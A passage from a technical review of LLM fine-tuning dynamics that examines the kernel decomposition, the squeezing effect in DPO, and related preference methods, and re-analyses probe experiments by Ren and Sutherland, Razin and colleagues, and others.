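The residual usually changes faster than the kernel, and this can reverse the direction a prediction moves. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes whose true probabilities were known. Some examples had labels that disagreed with their most probable class. At first, the predictions for these examples moved towards the true probabilities because the network was also training on similar examples whose labels did match. Once the network had learned those similar examples, their residuals were close to zero. Each mislabelled example's own label then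 had the most influence on its prediction, which moved towards that label.

### Treating a prompt and response as one input

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model makes one for each token of a response, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. Teacher forcing fixes those earlier tokens and the causal mask hides the later ones, so Ren and Sutherland can treat the prompt $x$ and response $y$ as a single input $\chi$. The model's output is a table of logits with one column for each token of the response, and each column is like the output of a separate classification problem.

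Suppose the model trains on a response of $L$ tokens in the input $\chi_u$, and we observe another response in the input $\chi_o$. The change in the prediction at position $m$ of the observed response adds up contributions from every position of the training response:

$$\bigl[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)\bigr]_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m(\chi_o)\; K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\; G_l(\chi_u)$$

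We find the change in the observed response's log-probability by adding up the entries for its actual token at each position. Ren and Sutherland's 2025 paper gives the kernel one $V \times V$ block for each position of the training response. Ren's thesis corrects this to one block for each pair of positions. Because $\chi$ includes the response, the kernel can differ between two answers to the same prompt, and the formula can describe how training on one answer affects another.

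With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each block has 2.5 billion entries. A pair of 60-token responses has 3,600 blocks, or about nine trillion entries, and each entry requires an inner product over all the model's parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the decomposition only to the first token of the response to keep the computation manageable, and still needs an approximation to fit the calculation in memory.

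Ren's thesis offers a cheaper estimate for GRPO, where each sampled answer contributes many tokens to an update. If we keep only the last layer's contribution, then raising the log-probability of token $y_u$ in one context changes that of token $y_o$ in another roughly in proportion to

$$\bigl(e_{y_o} - \pi_o\bigr)^\top \bigl(e_{y_u} - \pi_u\bigr)\; \phi_o^\top \phi_u$$

where $\pi_o$ and $\pi_u$ are the predictions in the two contexts. This is the same decomposition reduced to a single number. In the digit example it gives $0.61 \times 0.5 = 0.305$, as before. The result has a sign, so it predicts whether pushing down a token in a wrong answer will also lower the probability of a right one.

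To test the estimate, Ren ranked 100 competition mathematics questions by predicted harm, and again by the harm measured after an update. The top ten questions in the two rankings overlapped by 50% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 60% for another, compared with 17.5% and 21.3% for random rankings. Even a crude kernel therefore helps predict which answers an update will harm.

### What SFT does to other responses

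The SFT residual at each position is $\pi(\cdot \mid \chi_u) - y_u$, where $y_u$ now stands for the one-hot vector of the training token. The residual shrinks as the model learns the response. Ren and Sutherland found that ChatGPT's rephrasings of training responses became slightly more likely early in SFT and less likely later. Responses with their words in random order became less likely from the start.

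They explain these curves with two pressures. Training on a response pushes up the probability of similar responses through the kernel. It also pushes down the probability of every response other than the trained one, because probabilities must sum to one. The upward pressure weakens as the residual shrinks, so the downward pressure eventually becomes stronger. For scrambled text, they expect the kernel to be very small, which leaves only the downward pressure.

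However, the decomposition has no separate term for this push. If the kernel between two positions is zero, training at one neither raises nor lowers probabilities at the other, to first order. Two answers to the same prompt have the same context at their first token, so raising the probability of one first token lowers the probability of the alternatives. At later positions the contexts usually differ, and each next-token distribution sums to one separately. A steady fall at those positions must therefore come from a negative influence through the kernel.

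### How DPO adds a push in the other direction

DPO trains on two inputs at once, $\chi_u^+$ with the chosen response and $\chi_u^-$ with the rejected one, so two kernels appear:

$$\bigl[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)\bigr]_m \approx -\eta\, A_m \Bigl( \sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u^+)\, G^+_l \;-\; \sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u^-)\, G^-_l \Bigr)$$

$$G^{\pm} = \beta(1-a)\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi_u^{\pm}) - y_u^{\pm}\bigr)$$

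Each residual is the SFT residual times $\beta(1-a)$. The rejected response's residual enters with the opposite sign, so that response receives a negative gradient. At the first token both responses follow the same prompt, so the two kernels are equal and the $\pi$ terms cancel. Once the responses diverge, their contexts and kernels differ, and the $\pi$ terms no longer cancel exactly.

Here $a$ is the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the chosen response wins the comparison, so $1-a$ is the weight $w$ in the DPO gradient. The formula is $a = \sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\beta(1-a)$ starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.012 when $g$ reaches 20 and 0.00025 when $g$ reaches 60. Ren's thesis describes this factor as an equivalent learning rate that DPO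 sets separately for each pair.

Ren and Sutherland say that a larger $\beta$ weakens the update once the model separates a pair better than the reference model does. This is true only when the gap $g$ between the two models' separations is large enough, because $\beta$ also multiplies the whole factor that scales the update. The turning point is where $\beta g$ is about 1.28, which for $\beta = 0.1$ means a gap of about 13. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the factor from 0.038 to 0.054 at a gap of 5, but lowers it from 0.0047 to 0.0005 at a gap of 30.

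### How a negative push carries over to another context

Ren argues that the effect of a badly placed negative gradient can spread beyond the training example. How far it spreads depends on how severe the squeezing is on the training example, how similar the two inputs are, and how confident the model already is about the observed response. In the earlier example, pushing down "moon" after "The cat sat on the" raised every other word's logit in proportion to its probability in that context. Under the last-layer kernel, the logits in another context change in the same pattern, scaled by the overlap between the two contexts' features.

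Suppose that after "The cat climbed onto the" the model gives "roof" 0.70, "sofa" 0.15, and "mat", "floor" and "moon" 0.05 each. With an overlap that makes the effective step 0.5, pushing down "moon" in the first sentence raises "mat" in this one from 0.050 to 0.066. "Roof" slips from 0.700 to 0.696, even though it is the most likely word here, because the update favors words that were likely in the context where it was made. Under this kernel, a negative push in one context sharpens predictions in another only if the same tokens are likely in both.

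### IPO, SLiC and SPPO

Other preference methods also combine terms of the form $\pi - y$ and differ mainly in the weights. The table gives each method's weights, found by differentiating its loss. A positive weight raises the response's log-probability, and a negative weight lowers it. Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to a fixed earlier model, so $g = r^+ - r^-$.

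| Method | Weight on chosen response | Weight on rejected response | When the downward push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | none | there is none |
| DPO | $\beta(1-a)$ | $-\beta(1-a)$ | never completely, but it fades as $g$ grows |
| IPO | $2\bigl(\frac{1}{2\beta} - g\bigr)$ | $-2\bigl(\frac{1}{2\beta} - g\bigr)$ | at $g = \frac{1}{2\beta}$ |
| SLiC | 1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, then 0 | −1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, then 0 | when the gap reaches $\delta$ |
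| SPPO | $2\bigl(\frac{c}{2} - r^+\bigr)$ | $-2\bigl(\frac{c}{2} + r^-\bigr)$ | at $r^- = -\frac{c}{2}$ |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. It pushes in the same directions as DPO until the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses has widened by $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 for $\beta = 0.1$. Beyond that point the weights change sign and the update narrows the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says the squared error keeps the trained model's log-ratios near those of the reference model, a property the minimiser of the DPO loss lacks.

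For every pair, IPO's target is the reference model's log-ratio plus the same fixed margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same margin strengthens training on pairs where one response is only slightly better and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that it can also leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the margin, the trained model can reach zero loss and still favour that response.

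Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual weight. In the version that *SLiC-HF* (2023) applies to human preferences, one part of the loss pushes the two responses apart until the chosen one's log-probability exceeds the other's by a margin $\delta$, then switches off. It uses the model's current log-probabilities, without comparing them to a reference model's. A separately weighted term trains on a target response, as SFT would, and keeps pushing that response's probability up after the downward push has stopped.

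Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) works in rounds. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), the current model $\pi_t$ samples several responses per prompt, and a judge estimates how often each would beat the model's other responses. The loss for each response is

$$\Bigl( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - c\,\bigl(\text{win rate} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) \Bigr)^2$$

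where $c$ is a scale constant. A response that always wins has a target of $c/2$, one that ties has a target of zero, and one that always loses has a target of $-c/2$. The table shows the weights for a sure winner and a sure loser.

SPPO's loss has a negative gradient. At the start of a round, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so the loss gives a sure loser a weight of $-c$ and pushes it down as strongly as it pushes a sure winner up. *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up to the method, also describes the objective as separating the likelihoods of winning and losing responses. Ren and Sutherland claim instead that SPPO has no negative gradient and therefore no squeezing effect, and that this partly explains its good performance. Ren's thesis repeats the claim. The residual that Ren and Sutherland print for SPPO has its sign reversed and, taken literally, would push the winner down and the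 loser up.

SPPO stops pushing a response down once its log-probability has dropped by $c/2$. But the next round measures the drop from the newly trained model, so the push can start again. If SPPO causes less squeezing, the reason must be this limit or the fact that its responses come from the current model.

### Does relative influence stay stable?

The decomposition holds for any single small step, whatever the kernel is at that step. Predicting a whole training run requires another assumption, because the kernel changes as the parameters change. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. In classical theory, the kernel of a very wide network with a suitable initialisation and a tiny learning rate stays almost constant. Ren and Sutherland's assumption is weaker because it lets the kernel grow or shrink, as long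 as training on an example still affects roughly the same other examples most.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" tests directly on MNIST whether the kernel's relative size stays stable during training. The experiment used 200 images, 20 of each digit, and calculated the kernel for every pair of images after each epoch. It measured each kernel's size by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and averaged the norms for each pair of digits. The rankings were unsettled for roughly the first 30 of 1,000 epochs. After that, the average norm still changed a lot, but the order of the digits stayed fairly stable. The kernel changed much less late in training, the stage the paper treats as the closest match to fine-tuning.

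For language models, the full kernel is too expensive, so they worked from an inequality. The change in log-probabilities can be no larger than the learning rate times the norms of $A$, $K$ and $G$, which gives a lower bound on the kernel's norm:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \log \pi \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2\, \lVert G \rVert_F^2} \;\le\; \eta^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F^2$$

Every quantity on the left side of the bound can be measured. For one position, $\lVert A \rVert_F^2 = V - 2 + V\,C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is the collision probability. This value at most doubles as the distribution goes from flat to having all its probability on a single token, so the bound depends mainly on the measured changes and the residual. The paper also reports the average change in log-probability across all positions and vocabulary tokens, which shows whether the influence is mostly upward or downward. Both measures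 stayed fairly stable during SFT on several kinds of response and during DPO.

This is weaker evidence than the MNIST test. The kernel's norm could be far above the bound and change considerably while the bound stayed the same. The bound is also calculated from the same changes in probability that the kernel is supposed to explain. The inequality describes one update on one example, whereas the main experiments recorded log-probabilities every 25 updates, with four examples in each update.

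The measurements showed that training on a response does not always have the most effect on text with a similar meaning. SFT on a ChatGPT rephrasing affected other text written by ChatGPT more than it affected the original response, even when the other text had a different meaning. Late in fine-tuning, scrambled word sequences became less likely, and the lower bound on the kernel was high for them too. A high lower bound rules out a small kernel, so these sequences became less likely because training strongly lowered their probability, not because they were too dissimilar for training to raise it.

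Other work gives the assumption qualified support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured kernels during language-model fine-tuning and found that their size changed but their directional structure stayed very stable. If a kernel only grows or shrinks as a whole, training follows the same path at a different speed, and the paper proves a result of this kind. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports that the assumption of near-constant kernels also held in a test on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, compared with 2.8 billion for Ren and Sutherland's largest model.

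The kernel does not always stay this stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier proof that fine-tuning with prompts can behave as if the kernel were fixed, but only under certain conditions, and that meaningful prompts are critical to this. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their starting values, which makes the fixed-kernel approximation accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such guarantee. Ren's thesis acknowledges that the analysis becomes less reliable when training substantially changes a network's internal features, because the kernel then changes too. Large learning rates and long training runs make this more likely.

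*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, extends the assumption beyond what Ren and Sutherland tested. It cites their check as validation, then calls it reasonable to suppose that relative influence after pre-training resembles relative influence during pre-training. Neither of their tests covered the transition out of pre-training, and on MNIST relative influence was unstable in the early epochs.

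Even if the ranking of kernel norms were perfectly stable, it could indicate only which responses an update is likely to affect most, not whether they will gain or lose probability. The kernel is a $V \times V$ matrix that can also turn a push towards different tokens, so two kernels with the same norm can move a response's probability in opposite directions. Ren's thesis lists this as a limitation because most of its analysis uses only the norm.

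## Where did the probability go when models were trained with DPO?

We can't determine from the formulas alone which responses gain probability over a whole training run, so Ren and Sutherland measured it. Every 25 updates during DPO training, they used teacher forcing to compute the log-probability of each text in a fixed collection. DPO trained on only a few of these texts.

### Fourteen responses to each prompt

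The experiment used 5,000 preference pairs drawn at random from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people compared two replies from an AI assistant. A repeat used 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the replies. The models came from two open families: Pythia, at 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, at 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each update used four pairs, so an epoch took 1,250 updates. Each epoch included 50 measurements.

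To track more than the two trained responses, they took 500 of the training prompts and attached fourteen responses to each. These range from close variants of the chosen response to strings that are not language. The examples below are for the conversation about cigarette odor quoted earlier.

| Probe response | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, rejected response | (quoted earlier) | DPO pushes on these directly |
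| The starting model's own answer | | Its fall shows how far training has moved the model |
| Three rephrasings of the chosen response and three of the rejected one | "Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier?" | To see whether a push carries over to similar text |
| Chosen response to another training prompt | "Let's take a look at the next month's release schedule." | Irrelevant here, but trained on elsewhere |
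| Chosen response to a test prompt | A remark about searching for a recipe | Irrelevant and never trained on |
| Random English sentence | "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon." | Fluent, about the same length, no connection to the prompt |
| Words of the chosen response, shuffled | "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened? You cigarette something you a what" | The right words without the grammar |
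| Words of another sentence, shuffled | | Neither the right words nor the grammar |

The starting model wrote one rephrasing of each response and ChatGPT wrote the other two. ChatGPT was told to keep the meaning and change the words in the first of its two, and to keep the format and change the meaning as much as possible in the second. It did not follow the second instruction in the printed example, where the sentence is still a question about the smell. If this is typical, the two kinds of rephrasing differ mostly in wording, and comparing them is little help in judging whether training affects format or content more.

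### Most of the tracked responses became less likely

The log-probability of the rejected response fell throughout DPO. The log-probability of the chosen response rose at first and then fell, but always more slowly than that of the rejected response, so the gap kept widening. The plotted curves have this shape on both datasets for Pythia with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion.

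The early rise qualifies Ren and Sutherland's remark that none of the responses they tracked increased during DPO. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same curve for the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct: the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. A short run could end before the chosen response starts to decline. Ren and Sutherland's main DPO run lasted about eight epochs, longer than many developers would train.

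The rephrasings also became less likely, in an order that fits the kernel account. The rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the chosen response, and last the chosen response itself. DPO never trained on any rephrasing, so the difference between the two groups of rephrasings must have come from the pairs it did train on. Some of the upward push on the chosen response carried over to similar text, as did some of the downward push on the rejected response.

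The kernel account explains the remaining probes less well. Answers to other questions, random sentences and shuffled words also lost log-probability, much faster than they had during SFT at a similar learning rate. Ren and Sutherland argue that pushing down the rejected response is unlikely to cause this directly, because the kernel weakens the effect on unrelated text. That is a judgment, and their lower bound on the kernel for scrambled text is high enough that the direct influence could be strong.

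### The tokens that gained

To find what had gained, they looked at the most likely token at each position. They fed the model the prompt and the first $l-1$ tokens of the chosen response, took the highest log-probability in the vocabulary, and added these values over all positions:

$$S = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_{v}\, \log \pi(v \mid x, y^+_{<l})$$

During eight epochs of DPO, the average of $S$ rose by 50, from −113 to −63, even though the DPO loss has no term for the argmax tokens. For comparison, SFT, whose loss is designed to raise the log-probability of the chosen response, raised it by about 40, from about −130 to −90.

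For a response of 100 tokens, a rise in log-probability from −113 to −63 would raise the typical top token's probability from about 0.32 to 0.53 (geometric means). This is a large change, but almost half of the probability at such a position would still be on other tokens.

Ren and Sutherland describe $S$ as the log-likelihood of a greedily decoded response. This can be misleading, because in ordinary greedy decoding the model appends its most likely token and predicts the next token from the extended text. In $S$, the prefix always comes from the chosen response, whatever the model would have picked.

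Suppose the chosen response is "I like tea". The most likely first word is "You", with probability 0.4. After "I" it is "am", with probability 0.3, and after "I like" it is "to", with probability 0.5. Then $S = \log(0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5) \approx -2.8$. $S$ measures how concentrated the next-token predictions are along the chosen response. It is not the log-probability of "You am to", the string these three words form, or of any other text. The model would almost never write "You am to", because "am" is very unlikely after "You".

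$S$ is never lower than the log-probability of the chosen response, since the most likely token at each position is at least as likely as the chosen one. The two differ only at positions where the chosen token is not the most likely, so when $S$ rises and the chosen response's log-probability falls, the widening gap comes entirely from those positions. DPO therefore made the model more confident in its most likely token at positions where the human-preferred response has a different token.

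SFT also concentrates a model's predictions, so a rise in $S$ alone doesn't show squeezing. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, the predictions sharpened fastest along the response the model was being trained on. Under DPO, the top tokens gained probability while the chosen response lost it.

The measurement is also only loosely connected to the single-token theory because $S$ uses whichever token is most likely at the time. The theory predicts gains for the token that was most likely before the update, but $S$ would also rise if training replaced that token with a different one. Tracking the log-probabilities of the original top tokens would distinguish the two cases.

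The other feature is that $S$ is measured along the chosen response, while DPO pushes tokens down along the rejected one. The two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ, and at that token the squeezing terms of the upward and downward pushes cancel. If squeezing caused the rise in $S$, its effect must have carried over from the rejected response's contexts through the kernel. Computing the same sum along the rejected response would test for squeezing more directly.

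Ren and Sutherland also tried to track the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one. The values became too small for the computer's number format, so the researchers extrapolated part of the curve with a straight line. The result agrees with the rise in $S$, since both quantities changed faster under DPO than under SFT, but it adds little independent support.

The average change in log-probability across all positions and vocabulary tokens fits the simple picture less well. If one token gains and the thousands of unlikely ones lose, the average should be clearly negative. During DPO it was negative for nearly all the probe responses, but slightly positive along the chosen response, which is where $S$ rose. The upward push on the chosen response must have changed the pattern there during the part of training this measurement covers.

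*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that if updates lower both responses in a pair on average, probability moves to out-of-distribution responses, and it reports an experiment that confirms the shift. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's answer but less specific, since probability that leaves both responses has to go to some other response. The argmax measurement adds that much of it goes to the tokens the model ranks highest.

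### Longer SFT before DPO

On Anthropic-HH, Ren and Sutherland also compared running DPO directly on the pretrained model with running it after one or ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses. SFT and DPO used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so any change in speed between the two stages could not come from the learning rate.

Once DPO started, most responses lost log-probability much faster than they had during SFT. The longer SFT had lasted, the faster their log-probability fell. *From r to Q* found a similar effect of SFT on the chosen response, and here the effect also appeared in responses that neither stage had trained on.

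The theory predicts this for two reasons. Longer SFT makes the predictions more peaked, which raises the collision probability and with it the cut-off. It also eventually makes the rejected response less likely before the negative gradient pushes it down further. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Ten epochs of SFT on 5,000 examples make the chosen responses far more likely than they were in the pretrained model, partly because the model has memorised them, so their probability has further to fall during DPO. But this can't explain why random sentences and shuffled words fell faster, since SFT hadn't trained the model to produce them, so their fall is stronger evidence for squeezing.

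### Limits of the design

The largest of these models has 2.8 billion parameters, and none is more recent than early 2024. The DPO curves also come from prompts in the training set. Ren and Sutherland built a second probe set from test prompts, but used it to study SFT.

Every curve is an average over 500 prompts, so it can fall even if many chosen responses become more likely, provided a smaller number fall steeply. Long responses count for more because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens. The theory predicts that $S$ rises most for the prompts with the least likely rejected responses. The averages can't show whether this happened, but the same data could be used to test it.

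The experiment did not include on-policy training. Ren and Sutherland explain that on-policy responses change as the model changes, which makes them hard to track with a probe set collected in advance. That problem affects the curves for the trained pairs, but one could still train on fresh samples and track the same rephrasings, random sentences and argmax tokens. Their evidence that on-policy data behave differently comes from the logistic-regression simulation.

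Comparing DPO with SFT doesn't isolate the negative gradient either, because the two also differ in their loss weights, and in the main pipeline DPO starts from a model that SFT has already changed. Ren and Sutherland come closest to a controlled test with a variant that adds the rejected responses to SFT. In that variant, the argmax tokens gained less probability during DPO.

### Measurements in other models

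*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) repeated the probing experiment with computer programs. The experiment used 2,500 training pairs and 500 probe examples, with measurements every 100 updates. The models were DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. In one task, the chosen program was correct and the rejected one was not. In the other, the chosen program was more efficient than the rejected one, and the probes included programs that were faster or slower than the chosen one.

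Under DPO, every tracked program became less likely while the argmax curve rose. The rejected programs and their close variants dropped the most, and the chosen program's probability also fell when DPO followed SFT. Code has a much stricter format than conversation, so finding the same pattern there makes it less likely that the pattern depends on the style of chat data.

Yin and colleagues suggest that squeezing could help the model in the efficiency task if the argmax response is a faster program than any in the data. But if they compute the argmax as Ren and Sutherland do, it consists of the most likely token at each position in an existing program, chosen separately, and there is no reason to expect these tokens to form a program that runs.

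Mouiche and Bahi followed the original protocol most closely, with the same kinds of probe response, about 5,000 pairs, a batch size of four and the same learning rate. When they trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35. The log-probability of unrelated responses, including random sentences and shuffled words, fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of rejected responses, even though no update targeted them.

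The argmax tokens gained 5.85, about a ninth of the rise that Ren and Sutherland report. The two figures may come from different models, but the direction of the change is clearly easier to reproduce than its size. In an appendix, Mouiche and Bahi also report a fall of only 4.84 for the chosen response, with the same model and what they describe as the same training budget. That difference within one paper is a reason to treat individual values with caution.

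Mouiche and Bahi also trained two models with seven billion parameters, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The first three columns of numbers below are changes in log-probability on Anthropic-HH. The last column is the drop in the chosen response's log-probability divided by the increase in the gap.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Gap between them | Chosen loss per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | 0.82 |
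| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | +4.21 | 1.48 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | +0.82 | 0.07 |

They conclude that scale alone does not determine squeezing, because the two seven-billion-parameter models behave so differently. The figures support this, but LLaMA-7B is a weak example of a model that escapes the effect, because the probability of its rejected response hardly changed either. DPO's weighting factor $\beta(1-a)$ shrank by 43.5% in Pythia-410M but only 3.7% in LLaMA-7B, so DPO had barely begun to separate chosen from rejected responses in the larger model. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen response gained 1.13, again with little change in the weighting factor.

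Qwen1.5-7B's chosen response fell about half as far as Pythia-410M's, but the model also separated the pairs much less. For each unit of separation, its chosen response fell nearly twice as far, so the smaller total fall isn't evidence that a larger model is better protected. Comparisons between models should therefore hold the gap between chosen and rejected responses constant, rather than the number of epochs. Mouiche and Bahi report the change in the argmax tokens only for Pythia-410M, so their results for the larger models show which responses fell but not what gained probability.

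The largest model with relevant measurements is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from early 2025 that handles both images and text. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained it to caption photographs. They tested for squeezing with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 probes, comparing ordinary DPO with their own version, which pushes down less on rejected captions that are already unlikely.

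In the examples shown, ordinary DPO often left more than 80% of the probability on the top token, compared with 50–60% for the modified version. Ordinary DPO also moved the output distributions further during training. The total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, was about 0.45 for ordinary DPO and 0.15 for the modified version. Calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under ordinary DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under the modified version.

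Unlike most of the other evidence, these figures concern probabilities rather than log-probabilities, and they suggest that strong concentration also occurs in a model far larger than Ren and Sutherland's. They identify its cause less precisely. The total variation distance measures how much probability moved but not where it went, and the top-token figures come from selected examples. The paper is also unclear about which model the two runs started from. The main text says both began from a model trained with a smoothed form of SFT, but an appendix lists the same distance of 0.45 under ordinary SFT followed by DPO.

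Zhang, Cai and colleagues also use the term "squeezing effect" more broadly. In a separate experiment, the entropy of the model's predictions dropped sharply during ordinary SFT, which they call a clear indicator of squeezing. But SFT has no negative gradient, so that drop is the usual sharpening from fitting the training data. To attribute the concentration under DPO to squeezing, researchers would have to subtract this sharpening, for instance by training a second copy of the 72-billion-parameter model on the chosen captions alone for the same number of updates.

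## Is squeezing the reason chosen responses lose probability?

Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why chosen responses lose probability in off-policy DPO. But they derive the effect for a negative gradient alone, while every DPO update also pushes the chosen response up with the same weight. The combined effect of the two pushes depends on whether they act on the same next-token prediction.

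### Both pushes on the same prediction

Suppose the chosen response is a single token $c$ and the rejected response is a single token $s$. As noted earlier, the sharpening terms $h\,p$ then cancel, and the two pushes together change the logits by $h\,(e_c - e_s)$. The chosen token's new probability is

$$p_c' = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_s\,e^{-2h} + (1 - p_c - p_s)\,e^{-h}}$$

The denominator is below 1, so with fixed features the chosen token must gain probability, regardless of the step size or how unlikely the rejected token is.

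In the five-word example, pushing down "moon" alone lowers "sofa" from 0.10 to 0.070 and raises "mat" from 0.60 to 0.696. Also pushing up "sofa" in the same step raises it to 0.233 and lowers "mat" to 0.515.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove the same result for a model that spreads its probability evenly over some number of tokens. The formula above shows that the result holds without this assumption.

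Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix. They write that squeezing "still dominates" when the two contexts are dissimilar, and leave the interaction between the pushes to future work. With fixed features, then, squeezing can lower the chosen response's probability only through positions after the two responses diverge.

### Pushes on different predictions

After that point, the downward push on a token $s$ acts in one context, $u$, and we want its effect on a chosen token $c$ in another context, $o$. Multiplied out, the last-layer estimate introduced earlier gives

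$$\Delta \log \pi_o(c) \approx -\kappa \Bigl( \mathbb{1}[c = s] + \sum_j \pi_o(j)\,\pi_u(j) - \pi_u(c) - \pi_o(s) \Bigr)$$

where $\kappa$ is the step size times the overlap between the two contexts' features, and $\mathbb{1}[c=s]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is usually positive: Razin and colleagues found positive values for over 99% of the inner products they computed with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

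The formula shows two ways for the chosen token to lose probability. If both responses use the same token, pushing it down in one context also pushes it down in the other. If the tokens differ, the chosen token can lose probability only through the sum, which is large when the model gives high probability to the same tokens in both contexts. This second effect is squeezing carried from one context to another. When the contexts are identical, the sum becomes the collision probability $C(p)$ and the formula reduces to the earlier cut-off.

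Suppose both contexts have the same most likely token, with probability 0.8, while the chosen token has probability 0.05 and the rejected token 0.01. The expression in brackets is then about 0.58, so the chosen token loses probability. If the most likely token differs between the two contexts, the sum is close to zero and the chosen token gains slightly. If the chosen and rejected tokens are the same word, with probability 0.05 in both contexts, and the most likely token is also the same, the expression is about 1.54.

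Squeezing can lower the probability of a chosen response, but only if the model prefers some other token to the chosen one and has similar preferences along the rejected response. The direct upward push on the chosen response must also be too weak to offset the loss.

### One-word responses can still fall

Razin and colleagues tested the same-context case in real models. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. They picked one-word answers to be the chosen and rejected responses, ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen words, and then ran DPO on a single random prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

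| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
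| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Squeezing predicts that chosen responses should gain probability. The chosen word was usually the model's most likely word before DPO, so pushing down the rejected word should have raised the chosen word's probability, and pushing up the chosen word should have raised it further. Changes in the features can't reintroduce squeezing here, because the $p$ terms cancel in the residuals before the kernel acts on them.

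Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to how DPO changes the model's hidden embeddings. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction given by subtracting the rejected token's row of the output matrix from the chosen token's row. Tokens whose rows point in that direction gain probability, whether or not the model favoured them before.

In a toy model with two-dimensional unembedding rows (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the embedding along (−1, −1). With a step of 0.5, the logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2, and the logit of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting probabilities of 0.80 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.15 for "Yes" become about 0.42, 0.01 and 0.58. DPO has widened the logit gap between "No" and "Never", as it is meant to, but "Yes" is now the most likely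 answer.

This example leaves out the change to the output matrix, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. In Razin and colleagues' formula for that token, this change contributes $(1 - p_c + p_s)\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so any fall must come from changes in the features. In a later version of their paper, they conclude that squeezing "does not fully capture why likelihood displacement occurs". Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, describe the two papers' conclusions as well aligned.

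One-word chosen responses don't always lose probability. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one, the chosen label became more likely. Whether the chosen response gains or loses probability may depend on how the model represents the particular words, as Razin and colleagues' theory implies.

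### Similarity between the two responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues developed a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

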